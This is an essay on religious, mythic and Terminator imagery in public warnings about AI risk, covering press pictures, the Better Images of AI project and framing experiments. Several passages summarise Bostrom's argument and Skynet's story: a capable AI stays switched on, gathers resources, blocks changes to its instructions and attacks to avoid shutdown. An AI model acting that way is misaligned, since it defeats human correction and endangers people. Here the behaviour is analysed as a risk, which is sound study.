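# Demon, god and apocalypse imagery in public talk about AI risk

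## The demon, the god and Pandora's box: who used them and what they claim

People who warn the public about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe it in images from religion, myth and film. In 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk compared AI development to summoning a demon. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth wrote of "God-like AI". Commentators on science have long compared inventions that might get out of control to Pandora's box, and the killer robot of the *Terminator* films is a familiar illustration for news about AI. Critics reply that such language is religious, that it advertises the products the speakers claim to fear, or that it distracts from harm AI already does.

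Most of these images concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The people who use them are usually talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, or a superintelligence, a system that does that work far better than any human.

Two terms from the study of language help analyze these images. A conceptual metaphor is a way of understanding one thing (the target, here AI) through another (the source, such as a demon), so that people carry features of the source over to the target. *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, made the idea familiar. The mapping is the list of which part of the source stands for which part of the target, such as the summoner for the developer. Every mapping is partial. Nobody took Musk to mean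 that AI has horns, for example. Much of the disagreement about these images arises because listeners carry over different features.

A frame is broader than a metaphor. It is a storyline that selects some aspects of an issue and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. A person who hears about AI as a story of reckless experimenters will look for someone to restrain them, while one who hears a story of economic rivalry will probably want to develop AI faster.

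In everyday English, "apocalypse" means a catastrophe that ends the world. The Greek word it comes from means an unveiling, and the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, ends with a new heaven and a new earth after the destruction. Talk about AI can be apocalyptic in the everyday sense alone, or it can include the promise of a better world afterward.

### The demon

Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made his comparison on 24 October 2014 at the centennial celebration of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) department of aeronautics and astronautics. The head of the department interviewed him on stage, and the conversation covered rockets, Mars, electric cars and hyperloops, according to *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014* (2014). An audience member brought up AI by asking whether Musk planned to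 enter the field and whether it was anywhere near ready.

The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* has the full exchange. Musk first urged care and guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, to keep people from doing "something very foolish". He then said "we're summoning the demon" and described a stock scene from horror stories, in which the man with the pentagram and the holy water is "sure he can control the demon" but fails. The questioner asked whether this meant the trip to Mars would have no HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk answered that HAL was a puppy dog by comparison.

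In Musk's image, the summoner stands for the developer, the demon for a powerful AI, and the pentagram and holy water for the developer's safeguards. The punchline is about the summoner's certainty that he can control the demon, so the claim about AI is that the people building it overrate their ability to control it. Musk did not describe what the demon wants or what it does once it is loose, and the scene would work as well with any dangerous thing that a person summons in the belief that he can contain it.

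Musk's request for oversight fits the demon story less well than it seems to. If the pentagram never holds, the summoner should not attempt the ritual at all, but Musk did not ask for a ban. Oversight could mean that officials check the developer's safeguards, or that an authority has the power to stop development. The story gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Much of the coverage of Elon Musk's warning led with the demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, put it in the headline, as did The Daily Dot. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) led with the existential threat and reported his call for regulation. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quoted the whole passage, including the call for regulation. The Daily Dot closed with a joke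 about cursed amulets and hooded robes, which illustrates a risk of using the image, since people who find demons silly may dismiss the warning too.

The comparison is weakest on malice, because demons in horror stories want to do harm and the technical worry about advanced AI doesn't assume any such wish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out that worry at length in *Superintelligence*, a book Musk had recommended publicly a few months before the MIT event. The argument is roughly that developers give a system a goal, or train it until it acts as if it had one. The goal differs somewhat from what they intended, because intentions are hard to specify in full. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, acquires resources and prevents people from changing its instructions. A sufficiently capable system would therefore do these things and come into conflict with people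 without hating them. Researchers call this problem misaligned goals, and they call the effort to prevent it alignment.

"Why would a machine want to hurt us?" is a good reply to someone who fears a demon, but not to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't assume the machine is hostile. Older stories about magic fit his argument better. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the sorcerer's apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's tale *The Monkey's Paw* in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In both, the magic causes harm by doing what the user mistakenly asked for.

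A demon also exists before anyone summons it. Its character is fixed, so the summoner can only choose whether to call it and how to contain it. AI developers, by contrast, make their systems. They choose the data, training methods and tests, and they can examine weaker versions before building stronger ones. Most alignment research is part of this work, which people who think in terms of demons will tend to overlook. The word "summoning" is still partly apt, because developers, like summoners, carry out a procedure and wait to see what it produces. They train a modern AI model on vast amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and they find out afterwards what it can do, sometimes with surprise.

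Musk, who had been asked at MIT whether he would enter the field, went on to co-found OpenAI in December 2015 and to found xAI, which develops the Grok models, in 2023. He again gave his reasons for helping to set up OpenAI in a podcast interview of 1 December 2026, available in a Chinese transcript on the technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said he had feared that AI would escape control, while Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. He therefore wanted OpenAI to be an open-source non-profit that would counterbalance Google.

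Six weeks earlier, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson had asked him about the apparent swings in his position, from calling for a pause in training to building large models himself. Musk's reply is in another transcript from the same site, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said that the existential danger remained and that he had never denied it. No individual could stop the worldwide competition, he said, so he could either watch or take part, and taking part might let him help correct its course. His safeguard is to build a commitment to truth and a curiosity about the universe into the models from the start. This puts him in the position of the man with the pentagram in his 2014 story, except that Musk does not say he is sure his safeguard will work.

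He also told Isaacson how he thinks a system goes wrong. His main illustration of the danger was now HAL, which he had dismissed as a puppy dog in 2014. The ship's computer had orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them, and it satisfied both by killing them and delivering their bodies. The harm comes from conflicting instructions rather than ill will, which is much closer to the technical worry than the demon was.

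In the same conversation Musk argued that frightening stories about AI are a hazard. He said a superintelligence may absorb hostile logic if it learns from texts full of stories in which an awakened machine destroys humanity, and he wanted people who work in technology to supply more constructive expectations. Semana made this proposal its headline in *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). Whether models learn their conduct from fiction is an empirical question that Musk's remarks do not settle. If models do, his own best-known sentence about AI, the one about summoning the demon, is among the texts he would like to outweigh. The technology site TechRadar was still circulating it in July 2026, as a quote of the day in Afifi-Sabet (2026), *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*.

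### God-like AI

Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He wrote it as an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report. The essay opens at a dinner in a London penthouse, where a small group of experts discussed ChatGPT, DeepMind's Gato model and the billions of dollars then flowing into the field (reproduced in Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*).

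"A three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent," he wrote, so he would call it "God-like AI". He defined this as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision, and can transform the world around it. He argued that such a system could be beyond human control or understanding and could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He conceded that it was very hard to predict when it would arrive.

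Hogarth's definition of "God-like AI" is more modest than the name, since it doesn't require the system to be all-knowing, all-powerful or good. A human scientist also learns autonomously, understands a room without supervision and can change the world to some extent. The system Hogarth describes differs mainly in being "superintelligent" and in the scale of the transformation he had in mind.

His proposals were practical. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he urged companies to invest more in alignment research, cooperate instead of competing, and accept some government oversight. A later column, which Today in the Markets also carried, adds that legislators should question the heads of the AI laboratories under oath about safety risks. It also proposes that states replace the race between private firms with an international agency for AGI research,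 modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Two months after the essay, the British government appointed Hogarth to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It studies and tests the models that companies build, a much narrower role than that of a CERN for AGI. His choice of words evidently did not keep him from a serious post, but he was more likely appointed for his knowledge of the industry than for the phrase.

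The word "god" adds to "AGI" the idea of a being whose powers people cannot match and whose reasons they cannot follow. Hogarth feared an inequality of that kind. Definitions of AGI use human ability as the measure, which makes it easy to picture a clever colleague instead. If Hogarth was right about where the technology is heading, "AGI" was more misleading than "god".

The god metaphor has implications that work against Hogarth's argument. A god's arrival doesn't depend on funding or permission, so a reader who thinks of AGI as a coming god may conclude that it is inevitable. Hogarth argued that companies were choosing to race and could choose otherwise. The metaphor also leaves out the owners, investors and engineers behind an AI system. Courts can hold these people liable and legislatures can question them, and Hogarth wanted that questioning.

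Another unwanted feature of the god image is that it suggests worship, and Hogarth seems to have seen this. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *FT*, quotes the end of his essay, which is about his sister Rosemary, a doctor who learned in 2012 that she had an incurable brain tumour and died in 2015. Her family had hoped for a new treatment. Hogarth wrote that he therefore understood why people want to believe, and he called those who expect a superhuman intelligence to solve humanity's greatest problems "evangelists of God-like AI". He thus uses "God-like AI" both for what he fears and for what his opponents hope for. This gives the phrase some rhetorical force, but a reader who longs for such a being can take his warning as news that it is coming.

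The capital G also suggests a single being. Several companies are developing advanced AI, each with a series of models, and each model can run in many copies at once. Someone who imagines a lone deity is unlikely to ask how these systems interact or how rival owners might use them against one another. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a related complaint about his competitors in a clip included in Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*. He said people in the industry talk about building "this one true AI", almost as if they thought they were "creating God or something".

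Others in the industry have used the word "god" with quite different intentions, so the word alone doesn't show whether a speaker is warning about AI, boasting about it, selling it or worshipping it. Musk meant it as an accusation when he told Fox News in April 2023 that Page had wanted to build "a digital god". Avi Schiffmann, who sells an AI companion worn as a pendant, compared talking to such a system to talking to God, because it is always present and never judges; the Center for Humane Technology included his remark too. The engineer Anthony Levandowski set up Way of the Future. In Tech Policy Press' *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein described it as a religion in the full legal sense, with paperwork filed with the federal government, for worshipping AI as a new god. Giatti (2025), in *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'*,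 reported that technology leaders of diverse backgrounds were increasingly using theological language for an entity that on some accounts did not yet exist.

Musk has since compared humans to gods in relation to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and suggested that people may eventually worship AI. IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) reported these remarks from a preview of his 1 December 2026 interview, in which he also spoke of Page. Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026) identifies the interview as the first episode of *God Coded*, a Tablet Studios podcast hosted by Liel Leibovitz. In the interview itself, Musk said that humanity may turn out to be only the start-up program for a digital superintelligence, and that he hoped such an intelligence would watch over humans. The comparison to gods makes humans the robot's creators, who answer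 for what it does, whereas a start-up program has served its purpose once the larger system is running.

### Pandora's box

The third image, Pandora's box, is much older. In *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC, Hesiod tells how Prometheus stole fire from heaven and Zeus took revenge by sending Pandora to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. She came with a jar, and when she opened it, hard toil, sickness and countless other troubles escaped into the world. Only Hope was still inside when she put the lid back. The jar became a box in the sixteenth century, a change usually traced to the scholar Erasmus, who chose the wrong word for the vessel when he put the story into Latin. Classicists still disagree about whether Hope in the jar is a comfort saved for humanity or withheld from it.

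People who apply the Pandora myth to technology generally mean that some steps cannot be undone. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences from 1969 to 1981, retold it this way in *Pangs of science*. In his version, the gods wanted to keep humans from the full fruits of their growing power, and they used "a box which once opened could not be closed". Hesiod's Pandora does close hers, but the evils remain free. The two versions support different claims about AI.

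Hesiod's version matches the claim that some things cannot be taken back once released. This is literally true of parts of AI. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy the file, and the company cannot recover every copy. A published method is equally hard to withdraw.

Handler's version matches a stronger claim, that once the work has begun nobody can stop it. This does not follow from the first claim, since a leak of one model does not oblige anyone to train the next. The stronger claim is about competition and politics, and the history of Handler's own Academy gives a reason not to treat it as a law. In 1974 a committee of the Academy under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists paused the experiments and resumed them under safety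 guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year. AI may be harder to restrain because more money and more rival states are involved, but that needs an argument beyond the myth.

Other parts of the comparison fail more plainly. Zeus arranged for the evils to reach humanity, and Pandora did not make them, whereas developers make what they release. She acted out of curiosity, while the heads of AI companies have heard the warnings, and some have issued them. Pandora also opened the box only once, but developers decide many times whether to train a larger model, give it access to the internet or publish its weights, and they could choose differently each time.

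*A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, by the communication scholars Matthew Nisbet and Dietram Scheufele, lists frames that recur in debates about science, whatever the issue. One is "Pandora's box / Frankenstein's monster / runaway science". Its opposite is social progress, in which a technology solves problems and improves lives. Others concern economic competitiveness, ethics, scientific uncertainty and public accountability. The runaway idea is older than this list. In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani identified a "runaway" storyline in American discussion of nuclear power.

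Nisbet and Scheufele's category can include articles that never mention Pandora. Musk's demon would fit, as would Frankenstein, in which a maker loses control of the creature he built. A count of Pandora's box frames in the press therefore measures how often this kind of story appears, not how popular the myth is.

The definition also covers both a "call for precaution in face of possible impacts or catastrophe" and the fatalistic view that "action is futile, path is chosen, no turning back". Someone who wants regulation and someone who thinks it is hopeless can therefore tell the same story about a technology out of control.

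Musk called for precaution in his remarks at MIT in 2014. But in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), he told *The Economist* that superintelligent AI was now inevitable, that there was no point in trying to stop or slow it, and that people might as well enjoy the ride. He also predicted an age of abundance within ten years in which money would no longer matter. The forum user SmokingJoe (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*, summarised the same interview and noted Musk's doubt that humans would still be in control by then. Musk's forecast thus places the upheaval and the renewed world, both part of the older sense of apocalypse, at about the same time.

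He was not entirely fatalistic. In October, he told Isaacson only that no one could stop the competition alone, which leaves open what governments or companies might do together. Even in the July interview, he proposed a safeguard in which rival laboratories would examine one another's most advanced models for a week or two before release. Governments would use the findings to judge when they needed to step in.

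## Terminator pictures in the press and the effort to replace them

The Terminator mostly reaches the public as a picture, while the demon, the god and Pandora's box usually appear in words. The picture shows a metal skull with red eyes, and the article below it may never mention the films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. It later sends an android back in time to kill the mother of the man who leads the survivors. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays the android, and the skull belongs to the metal skeleton under its skin.

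A picture of that skeleton with a gun implies that AI has a body, carries a weapon, hates people, and will one day suddenly rise against them. The case for existential risk requires much less. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) reduced it to two statements: people may eventually build an AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals.

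Neither statement mentions a body, and a program could do great damage through computer networks or by paying and persuading people. A system that threatened everyone would need some way to overpower them. That could include weapons, but the system wouldn't have to hold a gun and, like the demon, it wouldn't have to hate people.

People who worry about AI disagree about how suddenly a catastrophe would happen. Skluug summarizes Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as describing a single system that quickly becomes strong enough to endanger humanity. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has described a scenario in which society comes to rely on AI systems that seek influence, then collapses when they fail.

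### Does the comparison discredit the worry?

Many people who warn about AI dislike comparisons to the Terminator. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who imagine robots with guns and a deep loathing for humanity will find the subject ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI risk. Piper, Yudkowsky and Harris all objected to the idea that machines would spontaneously turn malicious. skluug, who quotes both conversations, replied that this does not happen in the films.

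In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". It seems to have applied an order to eliminate threats far more widely than anyone intended. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. To stay switched on, it launches missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. The argument about misaligned goals covers both failures, so skluug is right that the story is closer to the technical worry than its critics allow.

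The columnist Matthew Yglesias, who had put the comparison to Piper on the podcast, took skluug's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He argued that the AI risk in the films is the nuclear war that Skynet starts off screen, not the androids that fill most of the running time. He also thought the films were realistic about politics. The heroes of the second film destroy the research that leads to Skynet, but in the third film they turn out to have only delayed it. Yglesias argued that this is because armies that fear their rivals will not give up such systems.

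skluug conceded some weaknesses. Time travel is absurd, and the war between humans and machines is roughly a fair fight, which a superintelligence would presumably not allow. On that point, skluug wrote, the real risk is worse than *Terminator*. The essay also accused people who reject the comparison of doing so mainly to avoid looking silly, and called this dishonest. That charge goes too far. Every comparison has likenesses and differences, and someone with one minute to explain a risk can reasonably stress the differences if the listener is picturing an android. skluug's practical warning is stronger: a speaker who denies any likeness to *Terminator* and then describes machines exterminating humanity will confuse the audience.

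Yglesias added that AI researchers who dismiss the danger blame the films for public fear, and he argued that worried researchers should therefore embrace the films. But a film can frighten people without teaching them what the danger is. Only experiments can show how such stories affect an audience, and one experiment used Skynet and Ultron, the hostile AI of a Marvel film.

Both writers were defending a comparison made in conversation, where the speaker can explain that the danger lies in Skynet. A picture editor can't add that explanation, and Skynet is a computer network with little to photograph, so the editor shows the android, the part of the films that Yglesias wants people to set aside. Someone can accept skluug's argument about the story and still object to illustrating articles with the android's skull.

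### How often robots appear

Yudkowsky was exaggerating about every article. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025), in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, examined how six German newspapers and magazines illustrated articles with AI in the headline or subtitle. They coded 818 images, 150 of them from 2019 and 668 from November 2022 to October 2023, when ChatGPT was new. An image could contain several objects, and the most common ones were these:

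| Share of all depicted objects | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

The later images contained 67 robots, 97% of them humanoid, so a robot appeared in at most one image in ten. This category covers friendly robots as well as menacing ones, so the share of true Terminator pictures must be smaller still. But the number of robots rose from about 35 to 67 because the papers printed more than four times as many images, so a regular reader saw more robots than before, along with far more pictures of other things.

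The people pictured were mostly the articles' protagonists, such as scientists, managers and artists. Robots illustrated only 8% of the later articles about generative AI, which produces text or images. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists who had encountered ChatGPT began to think of AI as a computer program instead of a humanlike machine. They also concluded that the pictures mostly matched the text, though their standard was sometimes generous. They accepted robots as suitable for articles about reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, because robotics uses it, although developers also use it to train chatbots.

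*The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the German result. The study used software to sort images from AItopics, a website that collects AI news, into ten clusters. The German team, Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, report that robots were the most common image type in the study and became more common between 2015 and 2019. They also found the quality of the data hard to judge, because the study doesn't list all its news outlets or explain in detail how the software coded the images.

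The two results conflict less than they seem to. The only year both studies cover is 2019, when robots were also the most common objects in the German papers after people. The fall came after Zhai's period had ended. The sources also differ, since a national newspaper can send a photographer to the researcher it is writing about, while a website that needs a picture within minutes will often use a stock image. The counting method probably matters as well. In the German study, a photo of an engineer beside a robot counts in both categories, whereas the software put each image into one cluster. An earlier conference paper by Kong, which the German team summarizes, fits this explanation. People appeared in 72% of the AI images in the *New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*, but when the pictures showed an AI application, it was typically a humanoid robot.

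Complaints about robot pictures often start from an image search rather than a newspaper, and search results can be full of robots while the printed press shows few. Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, describes how the clichés reinforce themselves online. Search engines and stock platforms favor familiar pictures, people reuse what they find there, and image generators learn from the result. When he asked ChatGPT for an image of artificial intelligence in January 2025, he got a humanoid figure with a glowing, transparent brain.

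News coverage of AI remained alarming even with fewer pictures of robots. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studied the text of 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Software labeled each sentence about AI by the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of warnings tripled.

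Two annotators then read 400 sentences with such labels, half from each period. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other found 31% and 67.5%. These figures apply only to sentences about danger, not to news about AI in general. Much of the increase came from specific misuse, such as fraud. Vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the sentences, but these were not necessarily about extinction.

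The German study found a similar pattern within a single set of newspapers. Risks featured in 26% of the images, taken together with their headlines and captions, in 2019 and in 39% in 2022/23, while the share of images showing robots fell by more than half. Counting robot pictures is therefore a poor way to measure how alarming the coverage is.

### Better Images of AI

The main organized attempt to replace these pictures is Better Images of AI, which opened a free image library in December 2021 (Price 2021, *New Resource*). The British non-profit We and AI manages it, and the BBC's research and development department contributed research, images and web development.

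Kanta Dihal, at the University of Cambridge, and Tania Duarte, at We and AI, wrote the project's guide, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023). In 2022 the project team held four roundtables with people who use images of AI, including journalists, marketers and academics, and four workshops on alternatives. More than 100 experts took part. Such discussions can show what professionals find wrong with the existing pictures, but not how the pictures change viewers' beliefs.

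The guide advises against eight clichés: the color blue, descending code like that in the *Matrix* films, human brains, science fiction references, white robots, white men in suits, AI in human form, and variations on Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. It objects to humanoid robots mainly because they hide the people who build a system and should answer for it. It also says that white robots associate intelligence with white people.

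In Michelangelo's fresco on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, God's finger almost touches Adam's. The AI version replaces one of the hands with a robot's. According to the guide, which draws on Beth Singler's work on religion and AI, this makes AI look like a god-like technology outside human control and also raises its developer to divine status. The picture allows both readings, but it is hard to see both at once. In the first, the robot is God and people are the creatures, while in the second the human is God and responsible for the robot. Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" could similarly express both fear and hope.

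Dihal and Duarte give four principles for choosing a better picture. Honesty means showing only what the technology can do. Humanity means showing people who make and use AI, not AI as a person. Necessity means asking whether the story needs a picture of AI. Specificity means showing the particular technology or effect under discussion.

Suppose an airline's chatbot has given passengers wrong information about refunds, and a news site needs a picture. A stock image of a white robot with a headset would fail the test of honesty, because the chatbot produces text and has no head or ears. A screenshot of the chat window is honest and specific but leaves out the people. To meet the criterion of humanity, the picture could show a passenger who received the wrong answer or the employee who has to deal with the complaint. If the story were mainly about passengers' rights, a photo of the refund desk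 would better meet the criterion of necessity. Here the chatbot's mistake is the news, so a good choice is an over-the-shoulder photo of a passenger at the gate, with the airline's chat window legible on their phone.

The editor might also consider a picture of parrots by the artist IceMing, described in *Visualising the digital transformation of work* (Smith and O'Reilly, 2025). Some of the parrots are tethered and others have more freedom. The image alludes to "stochastic parrots", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues coined for language models that recombine text without understanding it. The picture is specific to chatbots and contains no robot, but it also presents one side of a dispute about what these models do. It would suit an essay on that dispute better than it would suit the refund story.

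The guide's honesty principle is harder to apply to articles about existential risk, because they concern systems that do not exist yet. A rule to show only what AI can do now leaves an illustrator with little to draw. The guide also takes a position on the risk, describing fears of AI overthrowing humans as misplaced and AI technologies as highly specialized. The second description is outdated, since a single general-purpose model can now write software, answer medical questions and interpret photographs. An editor can still follow the other principles and show the people involved, such as researchers testing a model or a company head answering questions in parliament.

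Anyone can use the pictures in Better Images of AI's *Images of AI library* for free if they credit them under the Creative Commons license. The collection has grown through partnerships, including one with AI4Media, a European research network that commissioned three artists and held an open call. Together, the commissions and open call produced 14 pictures about human labor, power and the extraction of resources.

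Several projects followed in 2025. In January, the design community AIxDESIGN and the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision released a guide to making new pictures of AI from archive material, according to AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025). Duarte was on the team for the project, which is listed in the Lovie Awards' *2025 Winners* (2025). Also in January, Better Images of AI announced the winners of a contest about the history of diversity in AI education at Cambridge, according to AIhub's *Public competition for better images of AI* (2025). A larger competition with Digit, a British research center on digital work, drew more than 70 entries and awarded ten prizes. Smith and O'Reilly, who work at Digit, admitted that the center had used some of the clichés itself.

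It is less clear how widely newsrooms use the pictures. Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that the *Guardian* sometimes seemed to use them. She thought robots persisted because stock libraries offer little else, journalists work to deadlines, and writers rarely help choose the pictures for their articles. She had also searched the collection of artists' commissions for a healthcare client and found nothing that worked. This is a serious limit, because a collage about data and power can accompany an essay, but a hospital explaining a new scanning tool needs a picture of the tool. Mustaklem concluded that organizations should plan their pictures earlier, together with the research and the text.

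Vrabič Dežman supports the library but doubts that new pictures are enough. If search engines and stock platforms keep favoring the old ones, few people will see the alternatives. He also says that even if better pictures were widely used, people would not automatically understand AI better.

### Pictures of military AI

The Terminator's gun is less far-fetched when the subject is war, because autonomous weapon systems can select and attack targets without human intervention. Opponents of these systems often call them "killer robots". Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, found that publications on the subject often show humanoid robots holding weapons, pressing nuclear buttons or marching like soldiers. Such figures attract attention, which gives campaigners a reason to use them. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for an international ban, has a robot mascot called David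 Wreckham. Participants arriving at a conference in Vienna on regulating these weapons in April 2024 saw a cut-out of a metal robot.

Nadibaidze argues that the pictures still mislead. She cites Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who supports a ban. He objects to *Terminator* references because they suggest the problem lies in the future, although armed forces are already developing and using the technology. Armed forces also mostly plan to use AI alongside people, including for data analysis and logistics, and pictures of a robot uprising leave out the people who decide to use it.

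Some outlets now use photographs of soldiers, drones and fighter jets. Many of these come from the US Department of Defense's free collection, and they can be realistic without being accurate. For example, articles on autonomous weapons often show the MQ-9 Reaper drone, which Nadibaidze notes is not an autonomous weapon. By the standards of Better Images of AI, such a photo is honest but not specific.

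The metal skull appeared again in early 2026 on the cover of *Der Spiegel*, one of the six titles in the German study. Under the title "Tödliche Intelligenz" ("Deadly Intelligence"), the cover showed an AI-generated head, half human and half metal skull, with one blue eye and one glowing red eye. A content analysis would count it as one image among hundreds, although far more people see a cover than a picture on an inside page.

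*Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), published by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, criticised a cover story for combining drones over Ukraine, combat jets, Chinese robots and language models used in cyberattacks into one narrative about a machine that might destroy humanity. The story also never used the term "autonomous weapon systems", although states have discussed rules for them at the United Nations since 2014.

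HIIG also argued that AI systems have no intentions and that what matters is how people deploy them. That is a fair objection to the staring face on the cover, but it doesn't answer the worry that skluug defended, because people deployed Skynet too, and in the second film it attacked when they tried to switch it off.

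## What experiments show about fear, support and distraction

Journalists, campaigners and company heads chose most of the images described so far. Members of the public usually choose more ordinary ones when a researcher asks. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples resembled the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. After the researchers discarded answers that ChatGPT seemed to have written, 11,790 metaphors remained. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20.

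People most often compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, or to a brain (10% each). Search engines followed with 9%, then assistants and robots (including the Terminator) with 8% each. "God" came 18th of 20, with 141 answers, or about 1%. The group containing devils, angels, Icarus and fairy godmothers had only 78 answers, so Musk's demon probably occurred to very few people. The wording of the question may have contributed to these low counts, since asking for the best metaphor for how AI works invites people to describe a mechanism rather than a danger.

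People who did compare AI to a god mostly meant that it knows everything or is always there. They also tended to trust AI more and to be more willing to use it. Hogarth intended "God-like AI" as a warning, but these respondents used the same image almost as praise. The study can't show that the image creates trust, since people who already trust AI may prefer flattering comparisons.

A survey in March 2020 asked 1,936 US adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly half made a general remark about technology, most often about robots. Another 13% gave answers that fit the Pandora's box frame, and 9% fit the social progress frame. The Pandora's box answers were less apocalyptic than the name suggests, because they included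 worries about surveillance and jobs. Only 56 people, about 3%, mentioned the end of the world or an AI takeover, and 35 named the Terminator or Skynet.

Brewer and colleagues also tested the common belief that films make people afraid of AI. They questioned 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. On its own, how much science fiction people watched did not predict whether they gave a Pandora's box answer or whether their support for AI changed. Viewing was linked to changes in support only in combination with other habits. Heavy viewers who often talked about technology became less supportive than either habit alone would suggest, while heavy viewers who followed technology news became more supportive. The study was observational, so other differences between these people could explain the pattern.

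### One sentence and two pictures

The March 2020 survey also included an experiment, which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) describe in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. It ran more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when few respondents could have talked with a capable AI system.

Everyone first read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read that some say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many problems. A second read that some say it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both statements, and a fourth read neither. Within each group, people saw an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, two friendly robots, the villains Skynet and Ultron, or no picture, which made 16 combinations of text and pictures.

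Respondents then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). Support averaged 2.59 after the social progress text and 2.41 after the Pandora's box text. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the progress text would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the Pandora's box text about 55% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence, whose average was 2.50.

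The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the texts. Average support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the Pandora's box text to 2.70 among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the progress text. That gap of about half a point probably overstates the effect, because it compares the lowest and highest of 16 groups with only about 120 people in each. Even the lowest group was still slightly on the supportive side of the scale.

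If the result holds for news articles, the campaign against robot pictures would do little to change readers' support for AI by replacing a Terminator above a neutral report, though it might do more by replacing one above an alarming report. However, Bingaman and colleagues measured support rather than fear, and their Pandora's box sentence combined extinction with milder dangers, so nobody can tell what the mention of extinction contributed. The respondents also saw each message only once, while a newspaper reader may see similar pictures for years.

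### Longer warnings

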